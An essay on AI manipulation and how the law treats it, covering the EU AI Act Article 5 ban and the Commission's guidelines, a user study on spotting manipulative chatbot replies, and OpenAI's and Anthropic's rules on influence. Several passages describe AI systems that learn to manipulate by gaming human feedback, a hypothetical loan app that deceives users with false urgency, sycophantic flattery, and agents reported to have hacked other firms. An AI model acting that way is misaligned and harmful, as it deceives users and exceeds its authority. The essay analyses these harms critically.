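A method isn't acceptable just because it still works when people are told about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues told people that a hypothetical form about end-of-life care had a preselected option, and that option still influenced their choices. This is reassuring about honest defaults, but a default that signed people up for useless insurance might also keep working after disclosure.

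A practice can also fail the first question and still be acceptable. An employer who sends staff a fake phishing email can't announce it beforehand, yet most staff would accept the practice if they knew that such drills happen and why. So the second question, whether the people being influenced would mind if they knew, matters more. It is better to ask them than the developer.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

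The EU's AI Act has banned some AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. The ban applies only if all four are met and there is a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The first condition is only that somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so the arguments will mostly be about the other three.

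The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. An image that flashes by too quickly to notice is subliminal. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, often by exploiting their biases. They can include pressure that people notice but can't resist, which could cover the lonely chatbot. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

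Under the Commission's reading, a system can manipulate "purposefully" even if no person intended it to. It may learn to manipulate from its training data, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or by gaming human feedback. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", the provider can stay outside the ban by taking suitable steps to prevent likely serious harm. A company that has never looked for manipulation would find it hard to argue that it meets these conditions.

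Next, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The distortion has to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities will normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they may look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. Looking at individuals matters for learning systems, because one that badly misleads two users in a hundred could look harmless on average. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

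Finally, the behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

This last condition separates the law from the philosophical accounts. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it, because the discomfort it causes is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot clearly manipulates people. There is a reasonable case for the high threshold, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. But under this threshold, a system can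 manipulate people every day without breaking the rule. The rule would probably allow flattery that leaves someone a little too pleased with a business plan, though it might prohibit praise that persuades someone to stop essential medication.

### Two loan apps

Two hypothetical loan apps show how the conditions work together. The first tests several explanations of a loan's cost and keeps the one after which most users can correctly state the total they would repay. The second falsely tells users that a loan offer ends in ten minutes and learns which users borrow when they see this message.

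| Condition | App that tests explanations | App that learns who yields to false urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Openly gives true information | Deceives users and targets those who give way under pressure |
| Objective or effect | Helps users understand the cost | Gets more users to borrow |
| Impaired decision | No, users are better informed | Yes, if users skip comparisons and take loans they would have refused |
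| Significant harm | Unlikely | Likely if the loans are expensive or users are already in debt |

The second app is a strong candidate for the ban, even if its developers only set an algorithm to maximise loans and let a language model write the messages. Harm is the condition most open to dispute. If 2,000 people each lose €900, the total is €1.8 million, and €900 is a serious loss for somebody behind on rent. The same false deadline could also bring in €1.8 million by selling a useless €3 upgrade to 600,000 people. The Commission holds that the effects on individuals must be significant, so the ban probably wouldn't cover the upgrade. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might still cover it.

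If the algorithm learned to concentrate on people in serious debt, Article 5(1)(b) might also apply. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the European Commission gives over-indebtedness as a possible example. Loneliness doesn't count under this provision, because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it could still fall under the general ban on manipulation.

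The first app could also drift towards manipulation if its owner changed the reward from users' understanding to loans taken. The winning explanation might then be one in which every sentence is true but late fees are mentioned only at the end, after users have stopped reading.

### Amendments and enforcement up to late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the manipulation ban. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text, shows two new prohibitions in Article 5, on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, later than the other bans, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

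Two months before the amendment, the Commission reviewed whether the list of bans needed to grow. Some people it consulted worried about AI systems that enable addictive design or dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that existing bans already cover the most harmful cases. The Commission also plans to watch AI companions and mental support chatbots closely. It had little enforcement experience to draw on, because the rules for enforcing the bans took effect only on 2 August 2026 and countries were still choosing their authorities.

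The enforcement reported since then concerns other dangers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in mid-October, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, describes the case as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. The Commission's non-binding interpretation is still the main guidance on how the ban applies to a system that learned by itself to create false urgency.

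Other EU rules may apply to tested presentation sooner. The Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI and is adding 38 people to the office that monitors AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). On 31 August, the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot on its list of digital services under closer legal scrutiny (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*). Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks that their design and algorithms create. A regulator can ask what a company rewards in its tests without first proving that a particular user was seriously harmed.

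### What users notice

The law and the disclosure test would matter less if users could spot manipulation and reject it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* examined this in 2025 through interviews with 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant saw 11 pairs of replies, with one manipulative and one neutral reply to the same request in each pair, but wasn't told how the replies differed. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive and which one the participant preferred.

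Most participants noticed the obvious cases. When a chatbot added shopping links to advice about sleep, 31 of the 34 noticed, and 29 noticed when one posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed padding that prolonged the conversation. Some took these for ordinary politeness or thoroughness. When one reply praised a user for stopping their medication, a participant called it "heart-warming", then felt deceived after comparing it with the safer reply. People's own estimates of how much they knew about AI made no clear difference to what they noticed.

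The overall detection rate is uncertain. The paper gives 310 of 374 cases, or 83%, but also an average of about 7.5 out of 11, which is 68%. It also gives the number of people who recognised the flattery as 17 in one place and 25 in another. Perhaps the higher figures include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern. Both rates probably overstate how often people would detect manipulation in everyday use, because real users don't see a neutral reply alongside, and nobody asks them whether they are being manipulated.

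Participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognised the manipulation. Only one of 31 preferred the reply with shopping links, but eight of 25 preferred the flattery. One participant liked getting a flattering estimate of their IQ without entirely believing it, and another described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

These results show a risk in selecting replies by whether users accept them. Users would quickly reject the shopping links, but flattery would be much more likely to survive, because half of them don't notice it and some who do enjoy it. Users may also disagree about who is responsible. For the false counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. But when a chatbot gave what looked like invented references, slightly more blamed the model (13) than the company (11).

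### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also write their own rules about influence. Before October 2026, OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave, prohibited using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It also barred them from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

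Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) puts more weight on the method of influence. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign something has gone wrong. A business that builds a product on Claude may not have it use false urgency against the product's users. The constitution combines the reasoning account with the disclosure test, and it would rule out the second loan app's messages even if no one suffered significant harm.

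In many cases the two approaches should lead to the same reply. If someone asks a chatbot to frighten them into finishing their tax return, OpenAI's faithfulness value supports doing it, and its honesty value limits the chatbot to real penalties. Anthropic's rule also allows fear that is accurate and relevant. The approaches could differ when a user wants flattery. An instruction to be as encouraging as possible is good evidence of what the user intends but much weaker evidence that praise would be accurate. OpenAI's honesty value would have to prevent inaccurate praise, as Anthropic's rule about emotional appeals does.

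Both companies now rely more on judgement than on detailed rules. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate, and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Written rules also don't stop a company from rewarding behaviour that breaks them. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.
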